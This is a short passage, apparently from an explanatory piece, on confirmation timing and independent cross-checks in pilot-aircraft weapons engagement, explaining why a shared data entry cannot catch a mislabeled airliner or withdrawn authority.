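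If the exchange takes 12 seconds and targets stay in range for 40 seconds, the pilot can complete it for three aircraft but not four. Confirming mode and authority earlier, at the handover and after every change, would leave only the target and the order to confirm in the last few seconds.

The mislabeled airliner and the withdrawn authority go unnoticed for a similar reason. The pilot and the aircraft both rely on the same entry, so their agreement adds no evidence that it is right. The pilot needs a sensor image or a report from a different kind of sensor to catch a wrong label. Catching a wrong authority entry requires someone to ask the person who assigned the authority, preferably before bravo two is in range.
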